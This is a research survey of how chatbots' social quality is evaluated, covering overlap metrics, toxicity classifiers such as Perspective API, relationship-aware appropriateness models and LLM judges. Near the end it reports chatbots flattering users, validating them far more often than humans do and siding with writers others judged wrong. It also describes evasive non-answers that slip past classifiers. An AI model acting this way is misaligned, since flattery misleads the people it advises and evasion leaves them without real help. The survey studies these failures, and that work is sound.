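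The researchers built a collection of 58,137 dialogues to teach systems to do better. GPT-3 wrote the problematic remarks so that people didn't have to invent them. Crowd workers wrote the answers, usually after choosing or writing one or two *rules of thumb*, such as "You should look out for others." Their instructions, based on research about how to get people to listen, were to ask questions before objecting, show empathy and suggest a better course of action. Three other workers checked each dialogue for incoherent remarks and for answers that were harsh, accusatory or rude. The researchers had 13.9% of the dialogues revised after the first check and 3.5% after a second.

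They then trained two versions of a dialogue system called Prost. One generates only a response, while the other first generates a rule of thumb and then bases its response on it. The second version had slightly better automatic scores, with a BLEU-4 of 4.13 against 3.98 (out of 100) and a perplexity of 6.22 against 6.31. People also compared the two versions' responses to 400 contexts on five qualities.

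| Quality | Response only was better | Tie | Rule first was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 12.9% | 69.8% | 17.1% |
| Engaged | 12.7% | 70.7% | 16.4% |
| Respectful | 10.9% | 79.3% | 9.7% |
| Coherent | 12.7% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Overall | 21.9% | 48.3% | 29.6% |

The second version was rated better overall and also scored better. This agreement is weak evidence, because with only two versions, two unrelated measures would favor the same one half the time. The difference in prosociality is also small. If each context counted as one comparison, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

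The table also shows that raters found the second version somewhat more prosocial and coherent but, if anything, slightly less respectful. A developer who saw only the 0.15 rise in BLEU-4 could not have known which of these qualities had improved.

In a third test, the researchers gave Prost the rule that the crowd worker had used, and BLEU-4 rose to 4.51 while perplexity fell to 6.16. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the rule is a strong hint about what the worker wrote. The responses may also have become more prosocial, but people did not compare this version with the others.

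This setting favoured reference-based scores, since people had written the references to be prosocial and others had checked them for rudeness. But Kim and colleagues compared Prost with GPT-3 through human ratings alone, so the largest differences that raters found have no automatic scores to compare them with. Raters preferred Prost on prosociality in 63.4% of comparisons and GPT-3 in 9.3%. BLEU would also have favoured Prost partly because Prost, unlike GPT-3, had been trained on the new dialogues and could reproduce the workers' style.

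### Measuring content and politeness separately

Overlap metrics can still be useful in a study of social quality if they are used for a narrower purpose. *Can You be More Social?* (Wang, Papangelis and colleagues, 2020) used BLEU to check whether a system's replies kept the right content and used other measures for politeness.

Researchers worked with text messages between new drivers at a ride-sharing company and the staff who helped them sign up. Drivers were somewhat more likely to reply to polite messages, so the researchers wanted a system that could adjust its tone. They trained a basic system on about 187,000 pairs of messages, then a second system that also received a politeness score and a positive sentiment score for each staff reply.

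On BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, the basic system scored 3.17 and the second scored 9.89. A measure based on word vectors rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The researchers concluded that adding the social numbers had not harmed the content.

To test politeness, they had the second system write two replies to each driver, one with the original politeness number and one with a higher number. A politeness classifier gave the replies with the original number an average score of 0.60 and those with the higher number 0.74. For 200 messages, three crowd workers also judged which reply was more polite. The majority chose the reply with the higher number in 44% of cases and the one with the original number in 13%.

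This division makes sense. BLEU suits the task better than it suits chat, because a driver who asks where to get a car inspected needs specific information. The politeness result doesn't depend on overlap.

The BLEU result is weaker than it looks because the social numbers came from the real staff replies, which also served as the references. If the system received those numbers during the BLEU test, it had a hint about the reference reply. For example, a very positive number might indicate that the staff member had sent a standard message of congratulations. BLEU may therefore have risen because the system matched the tone or template of the reply, not because it gave better information.

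The BLEU figures also don't cover the politer replies. The evidence that these kept their content comes from crowd workers, who judged 34% of the original replies and 35% of the politer ones to be reasonable answers. Making the replies politer did no visible harm, but about two thirds of the originals were already inadequate. A different group of workers, in a test of positivity, accepted 58% of the original replies, so the standard seems to have varied between groups.

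The positivity test also shows why Wang and colleagues needed human raters as well as an automatic measure. Raising the positivity setting increased an automatic sentiment score by 77%. But workers found the reply from the higher setting more positive in only 28% of cases and the original more positive in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that positive sentiment, as the software measures it, isn't the same as a cheerful tone.

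### What researchers report today

Researchers who study empathetic chatbots still use the automatic scores but usually add human ratings. Raamkumar and Yang (2022) reviewed the field in *Empathetic Conversational Systems* and found 37 studies with evaluation results. Of these, 22 used perplexity, 18 used BLEU and 26 reported ratings by people. The most common rating questions were those on empathy, relevance and fluency that Rashkin and colleagues had introduced.

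Many researchers use BLEU while openly distrusting it. *MoEL* (2019) includes it "only as a reference". *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication* (2021) reports it but says that it has little correlation with human evaluation, including for empathetic replies. *EmpHi* (2022) uses it only to measure relevance and leaves empathy to human raters. *EmpDG* (2019) drops BLEU but keeps perplexity to measure general quality.

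Both *MoEL* and *EmpDG* justify their doubts by citing Liu and colleagues, whose volunteers rated whether replies were sensible, not whether they were empathetic.

The review by Lee and colleagues covers 146 studies of emotional-support systems published between 2020 and May 2024 and examines some of them in detail. All eight ESConv studies it examines used BLEU, and seven used ROUGE-L. They also had people judge qualities such as comfort or empathy. Of ten studies that used large language models, five list no human evaluation, and three of those five relied entirely on scores that compare responses with references or estimate how likely their wording is. These groups are small and selected, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but evaluation has clearly not improved everywhere as models have.

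In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) built a system that negotiates over job offers and camping supplies while taking account of the user's emotions. They treat perplexity and BLEU-4 as measures of general quality and report emotional appropriateness separately, both as an automatic score and as a human rating from 1 to 5. The table gives their results for job negotiations.

| System | Perplexity | BLEU-4 | Human rating of emotional appropriateness |
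|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 5.20 | 7.12 | 4.55 |
| Trained on preferences (RLHF) | 6.49 | 6.28 | 4.38 |
| Trained with emotion labels | 6.81 | 6.31 | 4.12 |
| PPDPP, which plans its strategy | 7.57 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| ProCoT, which reasons before replying | 7.84 | 5.62 | 3.82 |
| Trained on dialogues only | 6.98 | 5.81 | 3.45 |

The same system is best on both the automatic scores and the human ratings, and the top three are roughly the same. But the system trained only on dialogues has the lowest human rating, even though it beats both PPDPP and ProCoT on perplexity and BLEU-4. The same thing happened in the negotiations over camping supplies. The dialogue-trained system had learned to write like the reference dialogues, while ProCoT prompts a GPT-5 model that had not. This fits the suspicion about *FEEL* that training on the references can raise a system's overlap with them more than its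 social quality.

Part of the agreement at the top also comes from how the systems were trained. During PRISMA's training, the researchers favoured reasoning that led to replies similar to the references, and the RLHF system learned from the same preferences, so the higher overlap partly reflects how the researchers defined a good reply.

In another test, Kajare and colleagues removed the steps in which PRISMA infers what caused the user's emotion and how the user sees the situation. In the camping negotiations, perplexity improved from 4.46 to 4.34, but the automatic score for emotional appropriateness fell from 0.874 to 0.853. Both changes are small, but a developer who relied on perplexity would have chosen the version that scored lower on emotional appropriateness.

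Other recent work relies less on word overlap, or not at all. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) uses classifiers to compare the level of empathy in a response and its reference, rather than the words they share. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) describes a broader move from BLEU and ROUGE to direct ratings of qualities such as empathy, often by a language model. *EmoHarbor* (2026) scores support conversations on ten dimensions, including whether the user's mood improves. For *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 dialogues to check an automated judge's scores.

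Researchers could easily test the older scores against social ratings much more often. In the 2022 review, at least 7 of the 37 studies must have had both BLEU scores and human ratings, and at least 11 must have had both perplexity and human ratings. For *EmpHi*, five volunteers rated the empathy of four systems' responses to 100 dialogues, or 400 responses in all. That is four times as many as in the Twitter test that made BLEU's weakness widely known. Calculating BLEU for each response and correlating it with the empathy ratings would take a few minutes.

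## Classifiers that label responses as acceptable or not

Human ratings of empathy or respect measure social quality directly, but developers need new ratings for every version of a system. With a classifier, they collect human labels once, train a model to predict them, and apply it to as many responses as they like. The classifier needs no reference reply and, unlike perplexity and overlap scores, is based on people's judgments of conduct.

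In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built such a classifier in the usual way. They first defined a turn in a conversation as offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the speaker intended it. They then took 2,000 threads from Reddit, had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a response, and paid five crowd workers per thread to label every turn. They counted a turn as offensive if at least two of the five workers labelled it that way. They used 70% of the data to train the models, 15% to adjust them and 15% for the final test.

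A trained classifier usually gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, flag every response that scores above it and report what share of a system's responses they flagged. They can also discard flagged responses before users see them, as LaMDA's safety filter did.

The following terms describe a classifier's errors, taking the human labels as the truth:

- *Recall* is the share of unacceptable responses that the classifier flags.
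- The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable responses that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right.
- *F1* combines precision and recall with the same formula as ROUGE-L.

### The response alone or with its context

Many classifiers take only the response as input, so they miss responses that are offensive because of what they answer. "Good idea. A decent padlock costs about twenty dollars" is harmless advice after a burglary, but not after a remark about foreign neighbours. In the Reddit data, workers rated 91% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive. People agreed with offensive comments in about 42% of their replies, and with safe comments in 13%. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

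Lists of bad words catch even less. Baheti and colleagues tried a list of 378 words and phrases on the responses that workers had found offensive. It matched 66% of the ones written by Reddit users but only 3% of the ones from DialoGPT, whose developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data.

One of their classifiers, built on BERT, took a single turn as input and reached an F1 of 0.61 on replies. Another, built on DialoGPT, also took the earlier turns in the thread and reached 0.67, or 0.70 with extra training data. This difference is weak evidence that context helps, because the DialoGPT classifier had a larger lead on the first turn of each thread, where there is no earlier context (0.74 against 0.60). DialoGPT's training on Reddit probably explains much of the difference.

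The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise whether a reply agreed with an earlier comment, disagreed or was neutral. The best one had F1 scores of only 0.35 for agreement and 0.32 for disagreement, so the classifiers still could not reliably detect replies like the padlock advice.

### How errors distort the share of flagged responses

Most responses from a reasonably good chatbot are acceptable, so even a low false alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Suppose 1% of a system's responses are inappropriate, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the results for 10,000 responses.

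| | Inappropriate | Appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 5.85% of the responses as unacceptable, almost six times the true rate. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct.

Developers can correct the estimate by having people label a sample of the system's responses and measuring the classifier's recall and false alarm rate on it:

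true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%.

When inappropriate responses are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the sample gave a rate of 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 labelled responses. Having people check only the flagged responses would take much less work. Checking all 585 would find 90 of the 100 inappropriate responses and give an estimate of 0.9%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the ones the classifier missed.

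Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. With a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the classifier would flag 1.1% of responses. That is close to the true share, but only because the 40 inappropriate responses it misses roughly cancel out the about 50 false alarms.

False alarms also distort comparisons between systems. At the original threshold, a second system with twice as many inappropriate responses would have 6.7% of its responses flagged, only slightly more than the first system's 5.85%. A third system might have the fewest inappropriate responses, at 0.5%, but discuss subjects that raise the false alarm rate to 8%. The classifier would then flag 8.4% of its responses, the most of the three.

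### Toxicity scores and the end of Perspective API

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to other tools.

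Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition covers many failures of politeness and respect, but not friendly agreement with a prejudice or a lack of empathy. Jigsaw's service also scores each text without its context and uses only the first 501 characters, so an insult later in a response would not affect the score.

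Users can easily misread a toxicity score. Jigsaw calibrated its scores on a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Suppose that in such a set a score of 0.7, a common threshold, meant a 70% chance that a comment was toxic, or odds of 2.33 (0.7/0.3). If only 1% of comments were toxic, the odds would be 99 times lower, and the same score would mean a chance of about 2%.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a related test also changed. An apparent improvement in a chatbot's responses may therefore come from an update to the classifier. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check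 this by rescoring old responses. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts, which preserve a record but can't be used to score new responses.

The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing the model's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, let developers describe in a prompt what counts as a violation. Developers could presumably include norms of politeness, but the results would then depend on the wording.

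### Bias against dialects and identity terms

False alarms also affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues review later studies in which Perspective API disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, but missed much of the hatred directed at marginalised groups. The API also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it gave one insult a score of 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

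This matters for chatbots because a considerate response often takes up the user's own words. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of inappropriate responses, but its false alarm rate is 5% in conversations with most users and 10% in conversations with gay users, because the responses to gay users mention same-sex relationships. If 1% of responses are inappropriate in both groups, the classifier will flag 5.85% in the first group and 10.8% in the second. Trying to reduce the flags might produce a chatbot that avoids talking about some users' partners, which would be disrespectful. Correcting the figures requires a separate human-labelled sample for each group.

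Outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled its data. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective API's flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and closed competitors may be just as biased.

### Canary and the toxic Reddit remarks

Canary, a classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on their ProsocialDialog collection, labels a remark by the kind of response it needs and, if the remark is problematic, writes a relevant rule of thumb. Three workers marked each of the problematic speaker's turns in the collection as casual, needing caution or needing human intervention, for example in a medical emergency. The final labels preserved some of the workers' disagreement by turning one, two or three votes for caution into "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution" and "needs caution". A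 single vote for intervention was enough for that label.

The best version of Canary chose the right label in 77.1% of test cases, compared with 72.8% for a BERT classifier and about 42% for always answering "needs caution". This version had the advantage of starting from Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday conduct. Confusing "probably needs caution" with "needs caution" lowers accuracy as much as labelling an emergency casual, so the accuracy figure doesn't give Canary's recall or false alarm rate.

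Canary also labels the remark before the response, not the response itself, so it doesn't measure whether the response was appropriate. It can still help developers find conversations that need a careful reply, and its rules can improve that reply. When GPT-3's prompt included Canary's rules, raters preferred its replies to those it wrote with irrelevant or random rules, by 56% to 28%.

Kim and colleagues used classifiers like those Baheti and colleagues had built. They gave seven systems toxic remarks from the Reddit collection and classified each reply by its stance and offensiveness. They also counted the replies that contained words or phrases from a list of toxic terms.

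| System | Disagreed with the remark | Flagged as offensive | Agreed | Contained listed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, rule first | 38.7% | 19.3% | 4.6% | 13.3% |
| Prost, response only | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| BlenderBot 1 (Facebook) | 14.0% | 19.6% | 24.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 41.0% | 18.6% | 26.6% |
| DialoGPT | 6.6% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 3.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
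| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

The version of Prost that writes a rule of thumb first disagreed far more often than any other system, but the classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies as offensive. Instruct GPT-3 disagreed in only 3.3% of cases, and the classifier flagged 2.7% of its replies, so a developer who looked only at the flags would choose Instruct GPT-3.

Kim and colleagues think that many of the flags on Prost's replies were false alarms. To reject an offensive idea, a reply often has to repeat it, as in "It's not right to think gays are animals". Classifiers learn to associate the repeated words with offence and handle negation poorly. As evidence, the researchers found negation words in 88% of replies from the rule-first version of Prost, compared with 72% from the other version. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which Perspective API similarly labelled replies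 opposing hate speech as hateful.

The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues do not report having people check the flagged replies, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The 38.7% figure is also uncertain because classifiers recognised disagreement poorly in the original Reddit tests.

A system with few flagged replies can also fail to object to toxic remarks. About 90% of Instruct GPT-3's replies were neutral, and Kim and colleagues warn that a neutral reply to a toxic remark can seem to condone it. When people compared replies to remarks in ProsocialDialog, they judged the rule-first version of Prost more prosocial in 51.9% of cases and Instruct GPT-3 more prosocial in 11.9%. They judged Prost more respectful in 18.8% of cases and Instruct GPT-3 more respectful in 12.2%. These remarks were closer to Prost's training data, but the result suggests that a system can object to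 a remark without being rude.

### The same words between different people

Context includes the relationship between the speakers as well as their earlier turns. "You need to get out more" may be fine from a friend but not from a stranger. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, collected 12,236 judgements about such messages across 49 relationships, including sibling to sibling, landlord to tenant and student to teacher. Annotators first decided whether someone in that relationship would plausibly say the message. If so, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

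The researchers then trained language models to make the same judgement from the message and a description of the relationship. The best model had a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.70. Perspective API had an F1 of only 0.16 because it found 10% of the inappropriate messages. It was bound to do badly, since the researchers had looked for messages whose acceptability varied with the relationship, and the API gives a message the same score in every relationship.

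The better model's flags were wrong a third of the time, even though roughly 40% of the messages were inappropriate. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 25%. If the model made errors at the same rates on a chatbot whose responses were inappropriate 1% of the time, only about 3% of its flags would be right. Its false alarm rate on ordinary conversation is probably lower, because the test messages were unusually hard to judge.

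Jurgens and colleagues also applied the model to 47,801 lines of film dialogue. Of the lines it labeled acceptable between the original speakers, it labeled about 19% unacceptable in a different relationship. The film lines had no human labels, and false alarms could account for much of that 19%. The result supports the view that relationships affect whether a line is acceptable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

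None of the model's 49 relationships is that of a chatbot and its user, so a developer using it on a chatbot would have to add one or choose a substitute, such as a stranger or a colleague. In tests on relationships left out of training, the model did poorly on family and social ones but well on work relationships and defined roles such as doctor and patient. It might therefore suit a customer service assistant better than a chatbot meant to be a friend.

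A simple classifier could also detect condescension, a subtler fault, using only the model's judgements for the various relationships. On data with equal numbers of condescending and other messages, the classifier's average F1 for the two classes was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a large BERT model. On unbalanced data, which are closer to ordinary conversation, BERT scored higher, with 0.68 against the classifier's 0.62.

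### Patterns of dialogue acts

A different method judges a response by its function in the conversation. *Dialogue acts* are functions such as greeting, asking a yes-or-no question or stating an opinion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluate Dialogue Appropriateness by Using Dialogue Act*, trained a classifier to label them and applied it to conversations between people. For each act, they calculated how often each other act followed it when the speaker changed. A chatbot's response gets this score:

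score = P(act of the response | act of the user's last utterance)

If 60% of human replies to a certain type of question were statements, a chatbot that replied with a statement would score 0.6. The score for a whole conversation is the geometric mean of the scores for its responses.

In a test of the method, seven people rated the appropriateness of 2,716 responses from five chatbots and a human. The method's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.89 for whole systems, 0.36 for conversations and 0.22 for single responses. The system-level figure is based on only six data points. The method can help identify systems that answer questions with irrelevant questions, but it is weak evidence about any one response.

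It is even weaker evidence about manners, because polite and rude replies can perform the same act. The method also uses only the first utterance of each response. If someone asks when the library closes, the reply "Eight. It's written on the door, if you can read" would count as a plain statement, just like a polite answer, because the method ignores the second sentence, which contains the insult.

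### Acceptable replies that are no use

A system can avoid most flags by saying little. The Meena team's dummy chatbot, which answered only "I don't know" and "ok", would probably receive almost none. In the Reddit data, workers found 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 responses offensive, compared with 389 of GPT-3's. Flags alone would make DialoGPT look like the better conversational partner, but the workers also judged about 25% of its responses implausible in context, twice the share for GPT-3.

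*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that treated general quality and conduct as separate tasks. The first task was to develop automatic scores that predict human ratings, and the second was to build chatbots that respond politely to toxic comments. Nine teams entered the first task. The best entry had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the ratings on new data, and another fell from 0.52 on the data available during development to 0.02 on the new data. Nobody entered the second task, so the organisers tested three chatbots themselves.

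Seven annotators compared pairs of replies to 160 toxic comments. They chose the better reply in each pair, unless both were good or both were bad, for instance because they were unrelated to the comment. They also flagged any reply that was toxic or encouraged the user's misbehaviour. The organisers also calculated ROUGE.

| Source of the replies | Chosen as better | Flagged by people | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
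| DialoGPT with further training | 17.9% | 13.8% | 0.072 |
| GPT-3 | 27.3% | 14.9% | 0.065 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 0.097 |
| People | 44.3% | 7.8% | – |

Annotators chose GPT-3's replies more often than DialoGPT's, although they also flagged GPT-3's slightly more often. A classifier that reproduced these flags perfectly would therefore have ranked DialoGPT above GPT-3, contrary to the annotators' preference. ROUGE also ranked DialoGPT higher. BLEU scores for the three systems barely differed, ranging from 0.008 to 0.009.

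The competition's dataset shows more directly how much a classifier can let through. The organisers had used a commercial toxicity classifier and a list of swear words to select human replies that were not toxic. Annotators then judged 1,290 of these exchanges. For 446 of them (35%), at least four of the seven annotators chose the lowest category, which covered exchanges that were ungrammatical, too long or not good enough, or whose replies were too general to engage the user or discourage further abuse. Agreement between annotators was very low, with a kappa of 0.1, so the exact share is unreliable, but many replies that passed the automatic filter were not good answers to a toxic comment.

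Incoherent replies can also cause false alarms. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on specific tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one 4-billion-parameter model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, and the share of the model's replies it flagged rose from 27% to 49%. The researchers conclude that the increase reflected the model's inability to answer properly rather than unsafe behavior.

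When the same model was trained on true-or-false questions instead, only 5% of its replies were flagged. This training also tended to produce one-word replies to harmful requests, so the apparent improvement may have been another effect of incoherence. These tests concern dangerous requests, not everyday manners, but a politeness classifier could have the same difficulty with replies unlike those in its training data.

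Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's replies alongside any safety score. They calculate it with GPT-2, an older language model, and treat high values as a sign of incoherence. This is a sensible use of perplexity, since it could have helped developers notice the single-letter answers. But it would not catch a fluent evasion such as "Let's talk about something else", which is easy to predict and contains nothing offensive. Detecting that requires someone to judge whether the reply responds to what the user said.

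## Language models as judges of social quality

A large language model can read a conversation and judge whether the last reply responds to what the user said. Researchers who use a model as an *LLM judge* describe the standard in the prompt, so they don't have to train the model on labelled examples. The judge receives the context, the response and a rubric, which lists the qualities to assess and explains what high and low scores mean. It scores the response on each quality or, given two responses, picks the better one. Some researchers also ask it for a reason or a supporting quotation.

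A language model's scores can show whether a response is good enough only if the model is as strict as people would be. Asking the model to pick the better of two responses avoids that problem but can't show when both are rude.

The cruel reply to the user whose dog had died scored higher than the warmest reply on both BLEU and ROUGE. The table shows how the two replies score on a short rubric. The rubric scores are illustrative and did not come from a real judge.

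| Quality | Question (1 = not at all, 5 = fully) | "I am so glad that must be very funny" | "Oh no losing a friend hurts want to talk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Is the wording kind and respectful? | 1 | 5 |
| Empathy | Does the response show an understanding of the user's feelings? | 1 | 5 |
| Norm fit | Does the response suit these speakers and this occasion? | 1 | 4 |
| BLEU-2, for comparison | | 0.70 | 0 |

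The warm reply loses a point for norm fit because its informality would suit a friend better than a bank's assistant. A judge can take this into account only if the prompt specifies who is speaking.

Unlike a word count, a language model judge can relate "glad" and "funny" to the death in the context. If the user had written "My sister is starting as a comedian", the same reply would be friendly, and the judge could score it accordingly. It can also detect omissions, such as the lack of sympathy in "Poor concentration is common after a death."

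### Three recent judges

A language model's judgements of social quality have to be tested against people's. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) does this for social norms. GPT-4.1 wrote 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them, the speakers follow a social norm, in another third, someone breaks one, and in the rest, someone breaks a norm and then makes amends, for example by apologising. GPT-4o scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on consistency, naturalness, relevance, fit with the scenario, emotional appropriateness and social-norm appropriateness. Six graduate students, all native speakers, rated Korean and Chinese conversations on the same qualities.

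The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.928 in Korean and 0.945 in Chinese. These correlations were probably calculated from average scores rather than scores for individual conversations. For each language, Hong and colleagues publish the judge's and the human raters' average scores for six qualities in three types of conversation, and these 18 pairs of averages correlate at about 0.95. Much of that correlation comes from the conversations in which someone breaks a norm, which GPT-4.1 had written to be inappropriate. The human averages are also all multiples of 0.125, as they would be if each came from eight ratings, although the researchers report sampling 100 conversations of each type.

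The averages for social-norm appropriateness show a disagreement that the high correlations hide.

| Type of conversation | Korean, judge | Korean, people | Chinese, judge | Chinese, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 4.75 |
| Breaks it, then makes amends | 3.82 | 4.38 | 3.53 | 4.50 |
| Breaks it | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

In Chinese, the judge scored conversations with amends 1.45 points lower than those that followed the norm throughout, while people scored them only 0.25 lower. The size of this gap is uncertain if the human averages are based on so few ratings, but the gap appears in both languages. Such a judge could underrate a chatbot that apologises well after a blunder.

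The study's main result came from a human evaluation on 100 contexts from ProsocialDialog. People preferred a model trained on a sample of these conversations to one trained on an earlier collection 82% of the time.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses judges to look for broken norms in open-ended conversations with chatbots. It distinguishes norms between people, which a chatbot should know when it gives advice, from norms for the chatbot's own conduct. A norm about table manners belongs only to the first group, while a Canadian norm against asking uninvited questions about someone's wealth belongs to both.

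The norms came from NormAd, a collection of etiquette from many countries. Three chatbots answered 40 prompts created for each norm. One LLM judge then picked the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second decided whether the answer violated them. The table shows the results for prompts that did not name the country.

| Chatbot | Violated norms between people | Violated norms for its own conduct |
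|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 5% |

Naming the country cut Gemini's first figure to 16% but raised Claude's to 7%. Violation rates were lower for Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than for China and South Korea.

The main text does not name the judge model, and Cheng and colleagues leave validation by human experts to future work. The difference between countries may therefore come partly from the judge. If it assesses Korean manners less accurately than Swedish ones, its false alarm rate could differ between the two, just as a toxicity classifier's can differ between groups of users.

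The third study, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested five chatbots on 298 simulated users. A language model played the users, who were based on ProsocialDialog conversations and became more hostile as they defended their conduct. GPT-4o scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement.

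All five chatbots scored highest on tone. GPT-4o, the best of them, averaged 8.4 for tone but only 7.4 for empathy and 7.2 for ethical guidance. Three trained annotators also rated 70 of the dialogues. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' average ratings was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for tone, 0.38 for specificity and engagement, and 0.34 for ethical guidance. The annotators' averages were about equally reliable on all four qualities, so noise in the human ratings does not explain why the judge agreed with them less on ethical guidance.

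The researchers repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5. The ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same, but one finding depended on the judge. GPT-4o scored a version of Llama 3 with extra training on emotional support higher than ordinary Llama 3 for empathy (6.8 against 6.5) but lower for ethical guidance. Gemini also scored it lower for ethical guidance, but scored the two almost equally for empathy, at about 6.1 each.

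### Agreement with experts on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of language models as judges of empathy. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. They answered 21 questions from four sets, including Rashkin and colleagues' questions on empathy, relevance and fluency. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

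The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers. These figures slightly overstate how well Gemini compares with an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another individually but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is less noisy. By a rough calculation, a fourth expert as good as the others would have reached about 0.68 against that median. Gemini still agreed with the experts far more than the crowd workers did.

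The median also covers a wide range:

| Question about the supporter or response | Experts with one another | Experts with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Did they encourage the other person to say more? | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Did they give practical advice? | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Did they show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Did they dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

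Gemini did best at rating behaviors that are easy to see in the text, such as asking questions and giving advice. It did worst at judging whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, which matters most of these for social appropriateness. In one conversation, the experts called the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Gemini's ratings of that conversation resembled the experts', but its ratings of dismissive remarks were unreliable across the whole set. A developer who used Gemini to screen replies to people in distress would need human checks for dismissive remarks in particular.

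### Telling warmth from flattery

A chatbot can also fail by being too agreeable. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as excessive protection of the user's *face*, the positive self-image people try to keep up in front of others. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, includes a post by someone who found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up, while a human reader replied that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home.

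A GPT-4o judge checked replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice. On average, eight language models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for humans. The models accepted the user's view of the situation in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for humans. In a separate test, the models sided with the writer in 42% of posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

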